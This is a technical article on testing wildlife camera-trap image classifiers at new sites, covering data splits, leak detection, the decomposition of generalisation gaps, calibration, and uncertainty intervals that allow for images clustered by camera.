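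The scores for the two groups of places are not directly comparable, because it is harder to pick one photograph from 8,425 than from 1,349. Using the same 500 descriptions throughout, Li and colleagues found that the trained model's score fell from 14.67% to 2.87% when the number of candidate places rose from 500 to 8,425. Repeating a retrieval test on new images therefore requires keeping the number of candidates the same.

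Part of the drop between photographs comes from the descriptions. A description may mention a parked van or a shop sign that was gone four years later, which would leave even a perfect model with less evidence. A reviewer checked 240 descriptions from the unfamiliar cities and found enough supporting evidence in the separate photograph for 148. The evidence was not visible for 37 and was partial or unclear for the rest. The test measures the combined effect of time, direction and visibility, so it does not show how much of the loss the models could have avoided.

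## Splitting the data so that the test resembles deployment

Few developers can collect new test images for every use of a model. Most have one pool of labelled images, and the way they divide it determines what the score means. The procedure has six steps:

1. State the claim that the score must support.
2. Name the unit that will be new when the model is in use.
3. Assign whole units to training, validation and test.
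4. Keep a second test set from the training units.
5. Check for leaks, which are ways for information about the test images to reach the model or its developer too early.
6. Freeze the test set.

### The claim and the new unit

"The classifier is 90% accurate" is too vague to test because it does not specify which images. A park that leaves its cameras in place needs to know the accuracy at those cameras next month, while a company that sells the same classifier to other parks needs to know it at cameras that supplied no training images.

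| Claim | What is new | How to split |
|---|---|---|
| It works at the same cameras next month | The period | Train on earlier dates and test on later ones |
| It works at a new camera in the same region | The camera location | Keep whole locations for the test |
| It works in a new region | The region and all its locations | Keep whole regions for the test |
| It copes with a new species | The species | Keep every image of some species out of training |

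Testing the last claim also requires a different score, because a classifier cannot name a species for which it has no label. Inoshita and colleagues tested whether their models' outputs could be used to flag images of such species as unfamiliar. The AUC was 0.93 to 0.96 overall but lower in Wakayama, where the models also performed worst on known species.

Most units are nested, since frames belong to bursts, bursts to cameras and cameras to regions. Holding out a camera also holds out all its bursts, but holding out individual bursts can leave other images from the same camera in the training data. If several levels will be new at deployment, the developer should hold out the largest. Time should be handled separately, because either the camera or the period can be new without the other. A developer who plans to install new cameras next year needs test images from held-out cameras, taken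 after the training period ends.

The names in a spreadsheet may not match the units by which the data should be split. For example, three of the six camera placements in Wakayama are in a single stand of broadleaf trees, so holding out one of them tests the model only on a new view of the same stand. Similarly, two X-rays of one patient belong on the same side of the split even if the archive lists them as separate examinations.

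### Six ways to divide the images

| Split by | In its favour | What stays familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Random image | Simple, and keeps the mix of classes equal | Everything, often including the same animal one second earlier |
| Image sequence | Keeps near-identical frames together, and works with few cameras | The camera, the season and often the animal |
| Day, alternating or random | Separates most repeat visits, and keeps the seasons equal | The camera and the season |
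| Date, before and after a cut-off | Matches use at a fixed camera | The camera |
| Location | Matches use at a new camera | The region, and usually the species and equipment |
| Region | Matches expansion into a new area | Perhaps only the class names and the protocol |

A random split is reasonable when the images are unrelated, such as single photographs by different people. It works badly for bursts. Suppose each image goes into the training set with probability p, and a burst has m frames. The chance that a test frame has at least one frame from its own burst in the training set is

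1 − (1 − p)^(m − 1).

Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, used bursts of five frames, one second apart, and randomly assigned 90% of the images to training. For a test image from a complete burst, the chance that at least one of the other four frames was in the training set was 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%.

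Splitting by sequence solves that problem, but a deer that feeds in front of a camera for an hour can trigger many sequences. Splitting by day keeps most of these sequences on the same side of the split. For nocturnal animals, the "day" should run from noon to noon so that the split does not divide a night.

### Six cameras, three splits

Suppose a project has cameras A, B and C in a northern valley and D, E and F in a southern one. Each camera takes 100 pictures a month for ten months, which gives 6,000 in all.

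| Split | Training | Validation | Test | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By date | All six, months 1–8 (4,800 images) | All six, month 9 (600) | All six, month 10 (600) | Accuracy at these cameras next month |
| By location | A, B, D (3,000) | E (1,000) | C, F (2,000) | Accuracy at a new camera in either valley |
| By region | A, B (2,000) | C (1,000) | D, E, F (3,000) | Accuracy in a new valley |

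If the scores were 94%, 75% and 66%, all three could be correct. The project should report the first if its cameras will stay where they are, and the second if it is about to add a camera in one of the valleys.

The differences between the three scores are harder to interpret. The training sets shrink from 4,800 images to 2,000, so part of the decline could come from less training data. Cutting all three training sets to 2,000 images would remove that explanation. The 2,000 images in the location test also come from only two cameras, and the region test includes only one new valley.

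Rare species also complicate the location split. If badgers appear only at camera F, which is held out for testing, the model has no badgers to learn from and gets every one wrong. The score then mixes the effect of a new place with that of a new species, so it is best to report such classes separately.

### One held-out set, or each location in turn

The simplest way to split the data is to shuffle the list of cameras and assign whole cameras to each set until it is large enough. With one fixed test set, the developer trains only once and scores the model that will be released, and other teams can test on the same images. However, the score depends on which cameras happened to end up in the test set.

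Schneider and colleagues instead divided their 36 locations into five groups and held out each in turn. Their best network was 68.7% accurate on average, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points between groups. A single held-out group of about seven locations could easily have given 63% or 74%. The team chose this design partly because some species, such as Canada geese, appeared only at certain locations. Rotating the held-out group spreads that problem over the five results but does not remove it, because a species found at only one location is missing from training whenever it is in the test.

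With very few units, a developer can hold out one at a time, as Inoshita and colleagues did with three regions. Another option is to repeat a random split any number of times. Mesnage, Corbett and colleagues did this ten times in *Copy-paste augmentation improves automatic species identification in camera trap images*, each time drawing 80% of the locations for training and 20% for testing. But some locations are tested several times, and with ten draws each location has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of never being tested.

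All these forms of rotation require several training runs, each of which produces a different model, so the average result describes the training method rather than any one model. If the developer then trains a final model on all the locations, no unfamiliar location is left to test it on.

The validation set, like the test set, should come from cameras that are not in the training set. If it comes from the training cameras, the developer will choose the settings that work best at familiar places. If the developer rotates which cameras are held out for testing, each round needs validation cameras separate from the test cameras, since a camera used to choose settings cannot also provide an unbiased test of them.

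Assigning whole groups of images to one split can leave a rare class out of the test. To avoid this, Fergus, who grouped images by capture event and visual similarity, started with the rarest species. For each species he put the smallest groups into validation and then into the test, until each had about 10% of that species' images, and left the rest for training. This keeps rare species in the test, but the largest groups end up in training, so long visits by one animal are less common in the test than in the field.

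### A second test set from the training cameras

A score at new cameras is easier to interpret beside a score at the training cameras, so the developer should also set aside some images from the training cameras for a second test set. The developer can split these images by day or by date, because a random split would put frames from the same burst in both the training set and the second test set.

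The second version of iWildCam-WILDS, the camera-trap part of the WILDS benchmark, splits the data differently for this reason. In the first version, the test images from the training cameras were chosen at random. In the second, they come from randomly chosen dates. The training set has 129,809 images from 243 cameras. One test set has 8,154 other images from the same cameras, and another has 42,791 images from 48 new ones.

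In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many networks on both versions. With the random split, networks pretrained on ImageNet all scored similarly high at the familiar cameras, perhaps because so many of the test images from those cameras resembled training images, but their scores at new cameras varied widely. With the split by date, the two scores were much more closely correlated. The researchers had also changed the image size and some training settings between the two experiments, but they are confident that the split was the main cause of the difference.

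Some near-copies remain even in the second version, because an empty frame from Tuesday at noon looks much like one from Wednesday at noon. No split within a camera can prevent this.

### Finding leaks

Leaks between training and test data can make a test score almost meaningless. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026) cites a detector that scored 96% on a leaked split and 26% in the field. The paper reviews 201 journal articles on AI for camera traps.

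The most common leak is a burst with frames on both sides of the split. If the files have reliable timestamps, the developer can sort them by camera and time and look for neighbours that fall in different sets. Starting a new group after a gap of, say, ten minutes is safer than cutting the clock into ten-minute blocks, because a block boundary can split a burst.

Many archives lack such information. Fergus could recover a capture event or time from the file names of only 38% of his 48,364 images, so he also compared every pair of pictures in two ways. One used embeddings, the lists of numbers that a pretrained network computes from images. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction. The other used a perceptual hash, a 64-bit code for the pattern of light and dark, which changes little when the picture changes little. He linked images i and j if they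 shared a capture event or if

cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) ≥ 0.92, or d(hᵢ, hⱼ) ≤ 2 and cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) ≥ 0.80,

where e is the embedding, h is the hash and d counts the bits that differ. The second condition needs support from the embeddings because dark or overexposed frames have similar hashes whatever they show. Images connected through a chain of links form one group, and each group goes into a single set. This produced 27,357 groups, of which 24,321 contained one image.

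A final audit found no validation or test image too similar to a training image. This shows that the program worked, but it is weak evidence that the thresholds were right, because the audit used nearly the same ones. The audit also found that 16 to 18% of the held-out images shared a camera view with a training image, though they showed a different animal or moment. A high test score therefore supports a claim about familiar cameras. The classifier's macro F1 on animal crops from the test set was 0.991. On images from MammalWeb, a British citizen-science project, the full system named the right species, or correctly reported an empty frame, 88.8% of the time. The two measures differ, so the drop is only a rough guide.

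Images from one camera can also leak across the split if the camera has two names. Staff may rename a camera after replacing it, or two archives may contain pictures from the same project. Coordinates and serial numbers reveal some of these cases. To find the rest, the developer can average a few dozen empty frames from each camera and compare the averages across the split. Averaging blurs moving leaves and shadows but keeps rocks and trunks visible.

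Fergus found this kind of overlap in his MammalWeb test set, which he had believed to be separate. He compared the files' cryptographic hashes, which match only if the files are identical, and found that 1,039 of the 21,640 test images were already in his archive, including 954 in the training set. He removed every sequence that contained a copy, which left 20,212 images. The training and test sets could still contain pictures from the same cameras, so he also scored the models on 1,850 images from the 26 contributors whose files did not overlap at all. His first model did no worse on these images, which suggests that the remaining overlap had not inflated its score much, although the smaller set may be easier.

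Checks for identical files miss resized or re-saved copies, and perceptual hashes produce false alarms. In *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, a perceptual hash search flagged 7,042 possible near-copies between training and test images, but comparing the pixels and checking by eye showed that none were real. Both methods also need the training files, so a developer who starts from someone else's pretrained model often cannot use either.

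Preprocessing can leak information even when the training and test sets share no images. If a program subtracts the average brightness of the whole collection, the test images influence the training data. To prevent this, researchers can split the data first and calculate everything from the training set, as Miller and colleagues did when they scaled pixel values for their simpler models. Leakage through an average brightness probably has a tiny effect, but leakage through steps that use labels or choose features can have a large one. Inspecting the images will not reveal this leak, but researchers can check for it by deleting the test folder and rerunning the preprocessing, which should produce exactly the same training files.

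The experiment by Mesnage and colleagues has a subtler problem. They made extra training images by cutting animals out of existing training images and pasting them onto empty backgrounds, but they took both the backgrounds and their validation images from the test locations. The test is still useful for measuring accuracy at a site where empty frames and a few labelled pictures are already available, but it does not measure accuracy at a site with no earlier images.

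### Freezing the test set

Once the checks are complete, the developer should save a list of every file with its hash and set, and use that list in all later experiments. Some images added later will belong to existing groups. Fergus left existing groups in their sets and assigned only the new groups. His rule was to move both groups to training if a new image linked a training group to a test group, but this never happened.

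A developer can still make choices based on test scores after the test files are frozen. Fergus acknowledges that he chose his detector partly because it found about 97% of the animals in the MammalWeb images, compared with 84% for the alternative. Choosing between two detectors that far apart probably inflates the final score very little. Readers can judge the effect of such choices if the developer logs every use of the test set.

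A test set needs a new version number whenever someone corrects a mistake in it. Scores on the first and second versions of the iWildCam-WILDS familiar-camera test, for example, are not comparable.

### The iWildCam competitions

The first iWildCam competition is a good model for a location split. The organisers picked 70 training and 68 test locations at random. *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset*, by Beery, Mac Aodha and colleagues, also describes a validation set that combined five other locations with 10% of the images from the training locations, so entrants could track their accuracy at both familiar and new locations.

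The organisers' baseline network was correct about whether a picture contained an animal 74.1% of the time. The winning entry reached 93.4%, so a location split can reveal large differences between methods. The winning score comes from a random half of the test images, which Kaggle, the competition platform, held back for the final ranking. If Kaggle picked individual images, both halves contained images from the same cameras, and entrants who adjusted their models to the scores on the visible half were partly adjusting them to the cameras in the final test. Dividing the two halves by camera would have avoided this.

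The 2019 edition tested a new region by moving from the Southwest to Idaho. According to *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (Beery, Morris and Perona, 2019), only three of the eight test classes (deer, mountain lion and empty) also occurred in the Southwest images. The organisers therefore let entrants learn the other five, such as moose and wolf, from wildlife photographs shared on the website iNaturalist or from computer-generated scenes.

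The baseline's macro F1 was 0.125, but this number combines the effects of a new region, new species and a change from hand-held photographs to camera traps. Scoring the three shared classes separately would have helped distinguish these effects. There was also no official validation set, so entrants had to build one from the training material, none of which came from a camera trap in Idaho.

### What the split does to published scores

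Four field studies show how much a headline number depends on the test images.

| Study | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on new data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabak and colleagues | – | 81.8% | One location in Canada |
| Schneider and colleagues | 95.6% | 68.7% | 36 locations in Canada, a fifth at a time |
| *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms* | 96.8% | 36% to 91% | Several outside data sets |
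| Whytock and colleagues | – | 90% | 227 camera stations in Gabon |

Tabak and colleagues trained their network on 3.7 million images from the United States. According to Schneider and colleagues, the Canadian test covered only four species of hoofed animals at one location. They suggest that their own network lost more accuracy because it was trained on fewer backgrounds and tested at many new locations instead of one.

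The third study in the table, *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, supports the concern about testing on one outside source. Its classifier was trained on 3 million images from 18 American studies. Its 91% accuracy was for images from Canada, but on another outside data set it was right only 36% of the time. A team that had tested it only on the Canadian images would have concluded that it worked almost as well on new data as on old.

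By contrast, Schneider and colleagues' 27-point gap probably overstates the effect of changing location. Their 95.6% comes from the random split of bursts described above, so the leak probably raises it above the accuracy on new visits to the same cameras. Repeating the familiar-location test with whole bursts held out would show how much of the gap is due to the leak.

The Gabon study has the broadest test. Fergus and colleagues report that its 23,868 test images included species that were not in the training data. Alsini lists what is evidently the same classifier and also reports whether its labels can be used to estimate occupancy, the share of sites where a species lives, which ecologists often want to know. Estimates from the classifier's labels agreed with those from expert labels for three of four species, but were uncorrelated with them for chimpanzees. A classifier can therefore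 have an overall accuracy of 90% and still fail on a species that matters to the survey.

### How many studies test at new locations

Alsini recorded the strongest test in each of the 201 articles, which date from 2020 to August 2026.

| Strongest test | Articles |
|---|---|
| No measurement of generalisation | 16 |
| Random split of the same material | 61 |
| Later period | 15 |
| Other cameras within a site | 9 |
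| Other sites | 61 |
| Another data set | 39 |

The first three rows add up to 92 articles, so 46% report no result from a new camera. Alsini also counts a later period as a test beyond the training data, and by that definition 38% of articles have no such test. The share that do varied between 51% and 80% from year to year, with no upward trend. Systems already used in the field were tested this way about as often as those that had only run on archived images (42 of 70, compared with 69 of 114).

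Mesnage and colleagues write that most studies test only at familiar locations. In Alsini's count the share is a little below half, but the count relies on one person's reading and leaves out conference papers, where a growing part of this research appears. It may also overrate some of the 39 articles in the last row. Alsini notes that some articles claiming success on another data set test the training recipe instead of the trained model, and that others use photographs from the internet instead of images from working camera traps.

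## Measuring the gap and stating its uncertainty

The gap that a user would notice is the model's score at familiar sites minus its score at new ones. As with the 2018 camera traps, part of that gap may come from harder images at the new sites rather than from distribution shift.

### Hard sites and unfamiliar sites

Write S(A → B) for the score of a model trained on images from A and tested on images from B. Let P be the familiar sites and Q the new ones. The usual gap is S(P → P) − S(P → Q). Adding and subtracting S(Q → Q), the score of a model trained at the new sites, splits it in two:

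S(P → P) − S(P → Q) = [S(P → P) − S(Q → Q)] + [S(Q → Q) − S(P → Q)].

The first bracketed term is the difference in difficulty between the two groups of sites. The second is the performance lost by training on other sites, and it is the only part that better generalisation could remove.

Koh and colleagues use photographs of wheat fields to illustrate the problem. A detector has to draw a box around each wheat head, the part of the plant that holds the grain. The images come from 47 sessions, each with its own field, date and sensor. The training sessions are in Europe, and the test sessions are in North America and Australia. Farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, and tightly packed heads are hard to tell apart regardless of the detector's training data.

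The detector was 77.1% accurate on other images from the European sessions and 51.2% accurate on images from other continents, a gap of 25.9 points. Accuracy is the number of correct boxes divided by the sum of correct boxes, false boxes and missed heads. Koh and colleagues then replaced some of the European training images with half of the images from each test session. The new detector was 63.3% accurate on the remaining half, compared with 49.6% for the original. The lack of training images from the test sessions therefore accounts for about 13.7 points, roughly half of the first gap.

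The results for single sessions show why the distinction matters:

| Test session | Trained partly on this session (%) | Trained only in Europe (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatoon, Canada | 78.3 | 77.1 | 1.2 |
| Manhattan, Kansas, May 2016 | 73.5 | 53.2 | 20.3 |
| Maricopa, United States, March 2020 | 34.7 | 16.0 | 18.7 |

Kansas and Maricopa have similar gaps but need different remedies. In Kansas, training on local images brings the detector close to its European accuracy. At Maricopa, where the photographs have strong contrast and leaves hide some of the heads, the detector still does badly after local training.

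### Choosing the comparison

The score at new sites always comes from the original model. Koh and colleagues describe several ways to get the in-distribution score to compare it with, and these are the four main ones:

| Comparison | How to get the in-distribution score | Same test images for both scores? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Train a second model only on other images from the new sites | Yes | As many labelled images from the new sites as in the original training set |
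| Mixed-to-test | Replace some training images with images from the new sites, and train a second model | Yes | Some labelled images from the new sites, which can no longer serve as test images |
| Train-to-train | Test the original model on held-out images from the training sites | No | Very little |
| Random split | Shuffle all the images, divide them again and train a second model | No | One more training run |

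Test-to-test measures the second bracket directly, but few people have enough images from the new sites. Koh and colleagues did not use it for any of the ten data sets in their benchmark. They used mixed-to-test where they could, including for the wheat images and the RxRx1 cell images. Mixed-to-test may understate the loss, because the second model has to learn both groups of sites, not just the new one. It is also a useful check, because if no model can do well on both groups at once, the fault may lie with the type of model rather than the choice of training sites.

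A random split changes the test images as well as the training images. Koh and colleagues used one for a collection of molecules, which they had divided by scaffold, the core structure of a molecule. Average precision was 34.4 after a random split and 27.2 on new scaffolds. Many scaffolds occur only once, so the random test set also contained molecules unlike any in training. The team therefore thinks the 7.2-point gap probably underestimates the effect of new scaffolds.

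A train-to-train comparison can also make the gap look too large or too small. The wheat gap was too large because the new fields were harder. The gap was too small for a model that predicts star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews. After training on four product categories, such as books and electronics, the model was 75.4% accurate on those categories and 75.2% on clothing, so it seemed to have lost almost no accuracy. But a model trained on clothing reviews was 83.0% accurate on clothing. Clothing reviews were easier, which hid a loss of 7.8 points.

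### When randomly assigned sites make the cheap comparison fair

If the developer assigns sites to training and test at random, neither group is harder on average, and train-to-train becomes a fair comparison. Luck can still put more of the hard sites in one group. Suppose the scores of individual sites have a standard deviation of s. With a training sites and b test sites, all weighted equally, the chance difference in difficulty has a standard deviation of

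s √(1/a + 1/b).

Schneider and colleagues' standard deviation of 5.7 points between groups of about seven locations gives a rough value for s of 5.7 × √7, or about 15 points. The chance difference would have a standard deviation of about 7 points with 10 training cameras and 9 test cameras, as in Beery and colleagues' experiment, and 2.4 points with 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras.

CLIP, which had not been trained on either group, scored 4.5 points lower on the trans test, so such a difference probably did arise in 2018. *WildIng* reports a larger drop, from 50.1% to 40.0%, for its own model, which had not been trained on those cameras either.

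The camera-trap part of WILDS has many more sites. Koh and colleagues divided its 323 cameras at random and therefore relied on train-to-train. They trained a ResNet-50 to assign one of 182 labels, including "empty". These are the averages over three training runs:

| Test images | Macro F1 (out of 100) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Test set, familiar cameras | 47.0 | 75.7 |
| Test set, new cameras | 31.0 | 71.6 |
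| Validation set, familiar cameras | 48.8 | 82.5 |
| Validation set, new cameras | 37.4 | 62.7 |

The official result is the drop in macro F1 from 47.0 to 31.0 on the test images. Accuracy on those images fell by only 4.1 points. On the validation images, accuracy fell by 19.8 points and macro F1 by 11.4. The models were the same, but the 32 new validation cameras had a smaller proportion of empty frames than the 48 test cameras, and a different mix of species.

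Koh and colleagues expect the gap in macro F1 to persist when both scores come from the same test images, but they did not run that comparison and recommend that others do. Researchers still use the data set. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports macro F1 at the familiar and new cameras, and finds that CLIP does badly on the data set without further training.

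### Real shifts that cost little

WILDS cannot show how often a change of site does harm, because Koh and colleagues included a data set only if it showed a large drop in score. They also describe several realistic shifts that they examined and left out.

One involved photographs taken from cars, in which the model had to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as buses, pedestrians and traffic lights, appeared. After training on images from New York, it was 87.9% accurate there and 86.9% in California. Another version, trained on a mixture of day and night images, was 87.1% accurate on a similar mixture and 89.7% on images taken outside daytime. Earlier studies of the same collection had found that such shifts did reduce performance at locating and outlining objects. Koh and colleagues suggest that the simpler task of recognizing which objects are present is more robust, since tail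 lights are enough to reveal a car at night. The accuracy score may also hide some failures, because a model that always answers that a rare object is absent will be right most of the time.

Models that predict review ratings were only slightly less accurate on newer reviews when trained on older ones. Koh and colleagues trained one model on Amazon reviews written up to 2013 and another on reviews from 2014 to 2018. The first model was at most 1.1 percentage points less accurate in any of the later years. For Yelp reviews, the largest gap was 3.1 points.

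In another case, the scores differed greatly between groups, but shift was not the cause. The task was to predict, from police records, which pedestrians stopped in New York on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. With the threshold set to find 60% of all weapons, precision was 36.2% for white pedestrians and 13.5% for Black pedestrians. A second model, trained only on stops of Black pedestrians, did no better for them, with a precision of 13.1%. Without that second model, the gap would have looked like an effect of the training data. Koh and colleagues, who oppose the stops and any automated version of them, suspect that biased policing made the records for some groups less informative.

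They also rejected a genetics data set, in which models predict where two proteins bind to DNA in new types of cell. For one protein, average precision did not differ significantly between familiar and new cell types (64.9 and 59.6). For the other, it fell from 54.1 on familiar types to 42.9 on new ones, but models trained on a single cell type reached 62.4 on that type. The model apparently could not fit several cell types at once, so a better choice of training data might not have helped.

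### Accuracy and macro F1 on the same predictions

Accuracy and macro F1 can give very different gaps because they weight rare classes differently. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images from familiar cameras and 1,000 from new ones, with the same mix of classes. In each set, it labels 20 empty frames as deer and 18 deer as empty. Each set also has 20 badgers, and the classifier misses 4 at the familiar cameras and 16 at the new ones, labelling half of these as deer and half as empty. The F1 score of a class is twice the number of correct predictions of that class, divided by the sum of the number of images of the class and the number of times the classifier predicted it.

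| Class | Images in each set | Correct, familiar | Correct, new | F1, familiar | F1, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 800 | 780 | 780 | 0.975 | 0.971 |
| Deer | 180 | 162 | 162 | 0.890 | 0.876 |
| Badger | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.889 | 0.333 |
| All | 1,000 | 958 | 946 | 0.918 (macro) | 0.727 (macro) |

Accuracy falls by 1.2 points and macro F1 by 19. Both figures are correct, but which one matters depends on how the labels are used. Someone who corrects labels by hand has only 12 more to fix per 1,000 images, while someone surveying badgers has lost most of the data. Koh and colleagues chose macro F1 for camera traps because endangered species are rare.

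Some authors define macro F1 differently. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) averages precision and recall over the classes first, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. In the example above, this gives 0.92 at the familiar cameras and 0.80 at the new ones, so the gap shrinks from 19 points to 12 without any change in the predictions. Macro F1 scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

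Part of a gap in macro F1 can also come from averaging over different species, because WILDS averages over the classes present in each test set, and a rare species may appear in one set but not in another. Calculating both scores using only the species that appear in both sets removes this problem.

Balanced accuracy, the average recall across all classes (*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, 2026), is also useful. Unlike F1, it does not change on average under pure label shift. In the badger example, it falls from 0.89 to 0.69.

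### Busy sites, average sites and the worst site

The number of images per camera in the WILDS camera-trap data ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194. A score pooled over all images therefore depends mostly on the busiest cameras. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of the 8,000 images from one camera and 60% of the 200 images from each of nine others. The pooled accuracy is 88.6%, but the average over the ten cameras is 63.5%.

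The pooled score predicts how many images people will have to correct if images are spread as unevenly across future cameras. The average over sites better indicates what the owner of one new camera should expect. For the wheat images, Koh and colleagues average over sessions because the test sessions range from 14 to 200 images. A weakness of averaging is that a site with eight images counts as much as one with a hundred. In one Australian session, 88% of the images contain no wheat heads, and each of these scores either 0 or 100%. The session's accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points across training runs.

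A hospital or a park may care most about accuracy at the worst site, which an average can hide. But the lowest of many noisy scores will usually be below the true accuracy, even if the classifier is equally accurate at every site. If a classifier were 80% accurate at each of 20 cameras and were tested on 50 independent images from each, the worst camera would typically score about 69%.

Koh and colleagues allowed for this when they tested a model on Yelp reviews. The model averaged 71.5% accuracy across new reviewers, with 25 reviews from each. At the tenth percentile, the level that nine tenths of reviewers reach or exceed, accuracy was only 56.0%. The researchers calculated that if the model were equally accurate for everyone, chance alone would put the tenth percentile at 60.1%. So only about 4 points of the 15.5-point gap between the average and the tenth percentile are evidence of real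 differences between reviewers.

### Whether the confidence scores still mean anything

A classifier usually gives each prediction a confidence between 0 and 1. The classifier is calibrated if these numbers match how often it is right, so that it gets about 80% of the predictions with a confidence of 0.8 correct. To measure calibration, an evaluator can sort the predictions into bins by confidence and calculate

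Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. This is the expected calibration error, and 0 is ideal.

Calibration matters when users accept confident predictions and check the rest by hand. Suppose 1,000 predictions at a new site each have a confidence of 0.9, but only 750 are right. A user who trusts the confidence scores expects 100 mistakes and gets 250. Koh and colleagues cite studies in which confidence estimates drifted over time and distribution shifts made it hard to keep the share of rejected predictions at the intended level.

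The evaluator should measure calibration separately for each site, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out when the sites are pooled. Suppose a model's confidence is always 0.8, but it is 95% accurate at one site and 65% accurate at another. If both sites supply the same number of images, the pooled accuracy is 80% and the model looks perfectly calibrated.

### What 23,275 images from nine cameras are worth

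Standard formulas for the uncertainty of a score assume that the images are independent, but images from the same camera are not. WILDS has a validation set and a test set that both contain images from randomly chosen days at the training cameras, yet accuracy was 82.5% on the validation set and 75.7% on the test set. If the images were independent, accuracy on two sets of this size would rarely differ by more than 1.3 points.

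Medical researchers have the same problem when they recruit many patients from a few practices. They use the design effect, the factor by which such grouping increases the variance of an average. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the standard formula,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of observations per group. Here ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, which measures how alike observations from the same group are, and not the relative increase in error that had this symbol earlier. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the two extremes. If patients at one practice are no more alike than any others, the effective sample size is the number of patients. If they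 are identical, it is the number of practices.

The trans test set of Beery and colleagues has 23,275 images from nine locations, or about 2,586 per location. Suppose ρ is 0.05. The design effect is then

1 + 2,585 × 0.05 ≈ 130,

and the images carry as much information as about 180 independent ones. If the measured error is 20%, its 95% interval is about ±6 points. Treating the images as independent would give ±0.5.

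More pictures from the same nine cameras would hardly help. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of sites divided by ρ, which is 9 / 0.05 = 180 here. By the same formula, 100 images from each of 41 cameras would give an interval of about ±3 points, which is half as wide as the nine-camera interval and requires less than a fifth of the labelling.

The value of 0.05 for ρ is an assumption and may be optimistic. For answers that are either right or wrong, ρ is roughly s² / (p(1 − p)), where p is the average error rate and s is the standard deviation of the error rate between sites. With an error rate of 20%, a ρ of 0.05 corresponds to an s of about 9 points. The s of 15 points estimated from Schneider and colleagues' results corresponds to a ρ of about 0.11 at their error rate, which would widen the interval to about ±9 points. This is only a rough guide, because part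 of their variation may come from training a new network for each group.

Evaluators can also estimate ρ from their own test results. They first calculate the variance of the score with and without allowing for the grouping, and the ratio of the two is the design effect. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* then turns the formula round:

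ρ = (design effect − 1) / (m − 1).

The effective sample size shrinks further when cameras supply unequal numbers of images. If one of the nine cameras supplied half of the images and the other eight supplied equal shares of the rest, it would fall from about 180 to about 70.

### Standard errors that allow for sites

An evaluator does not need to know ρ to calculate an interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for tests of language models in which several questions concern the same passage. Applied to cameras, it is

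SE² = (1/N²) Σⱼ ( Σᵢ (sᵢⱼ − s̄) )²,

where sᵢⱼ is the score of image i at site j, s̄ is the average score and N is the number of images. The evaluator adds up the deviations from the average at each site before squaring. If the images at a site are unrelated, their deviations mostly cancel, but if the whole site is hard, they add up. On one reading test, this standard error was about three times the ordinary one. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups beside the number of questions.

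*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) extends this approach to scores such as macro F1 and tests it in simulations with 50 to 200 groups of 100 to 300 observations. When all the observations in a group were strongly correlated, ordinary 95% intervals for macro F1 contained the true value only 36 to 44% of the time, while intervals that accounted for the groups contained it 91 to 95% of the time. When the correlation faded between observations further apart, the ordinary intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Camera-trap images have both kinds of correlation, because the background stays the same for months and successive frames resemble each other for a few seconds.

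In the wheat results, both detectors in the mixed-to-test comparison were scored on the same 21 sessions, so the evaluator can calculate a gap for each session and put an interval on the average gap. The gaps average 13.7 points with a standard deviation of 8.3, which gives a 95% interval of about 10 to 17 points. Ignoring the pairing would widen the interval to about ±9 points, because it would include the large differences in difficulty between sessions, which affect both detectors. The train-to-train comparison can't be paired this way because its two scores come from different sites.

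But the 21 sessions come from only five institutions, and sessions from the same institution tend to have similar gaps. Treating the institutions as the units gives an average gap of 14 points and an interval of about 2 to 26. Hong and colleagues advise grouping at the highest level at which units are independent. The narrower interval applies to new sessions at these five institutions, while the wider one is more appropriate for a claim about institutions in general.

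Published scores often come with a different kind of uncertainty. In WILDS, the macro F1 of 31.0 at new cameras has a standard deviation of 1.3 across three training runs, all scored on the same 48 cameras. This does not measure how much the result would change with 48 other cameras.

### Resampling whole sites

The bootstrap is an alternative that works for almost any score. With nine test cameras, an evaluator draws nine cameras at random, allowing repeats, and takes all the images from each, counting them twice if the camera was drawn twice. The evaluator then calculates the score and repeats the whole process a few thousand times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the results. For a train-to-train gap, each repetition resamples the familiar and the new cameras separately and takes the difference between their scores.

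*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* resamples camera sites in this way and reports an accuracy of 90.1% on new data, with an interval of 89.4 to 90.8%. Intervals that account for the grouping can therefore still be narrow. Fergus resampled whole image sequences and whole contributors, and reports an accuracy of 88.8% on MammalWeb images, with an interval of 88.0 to 89.5%. Treating the 20,212 images as independent would give a narrower interval of 88.4 to 89.2%.

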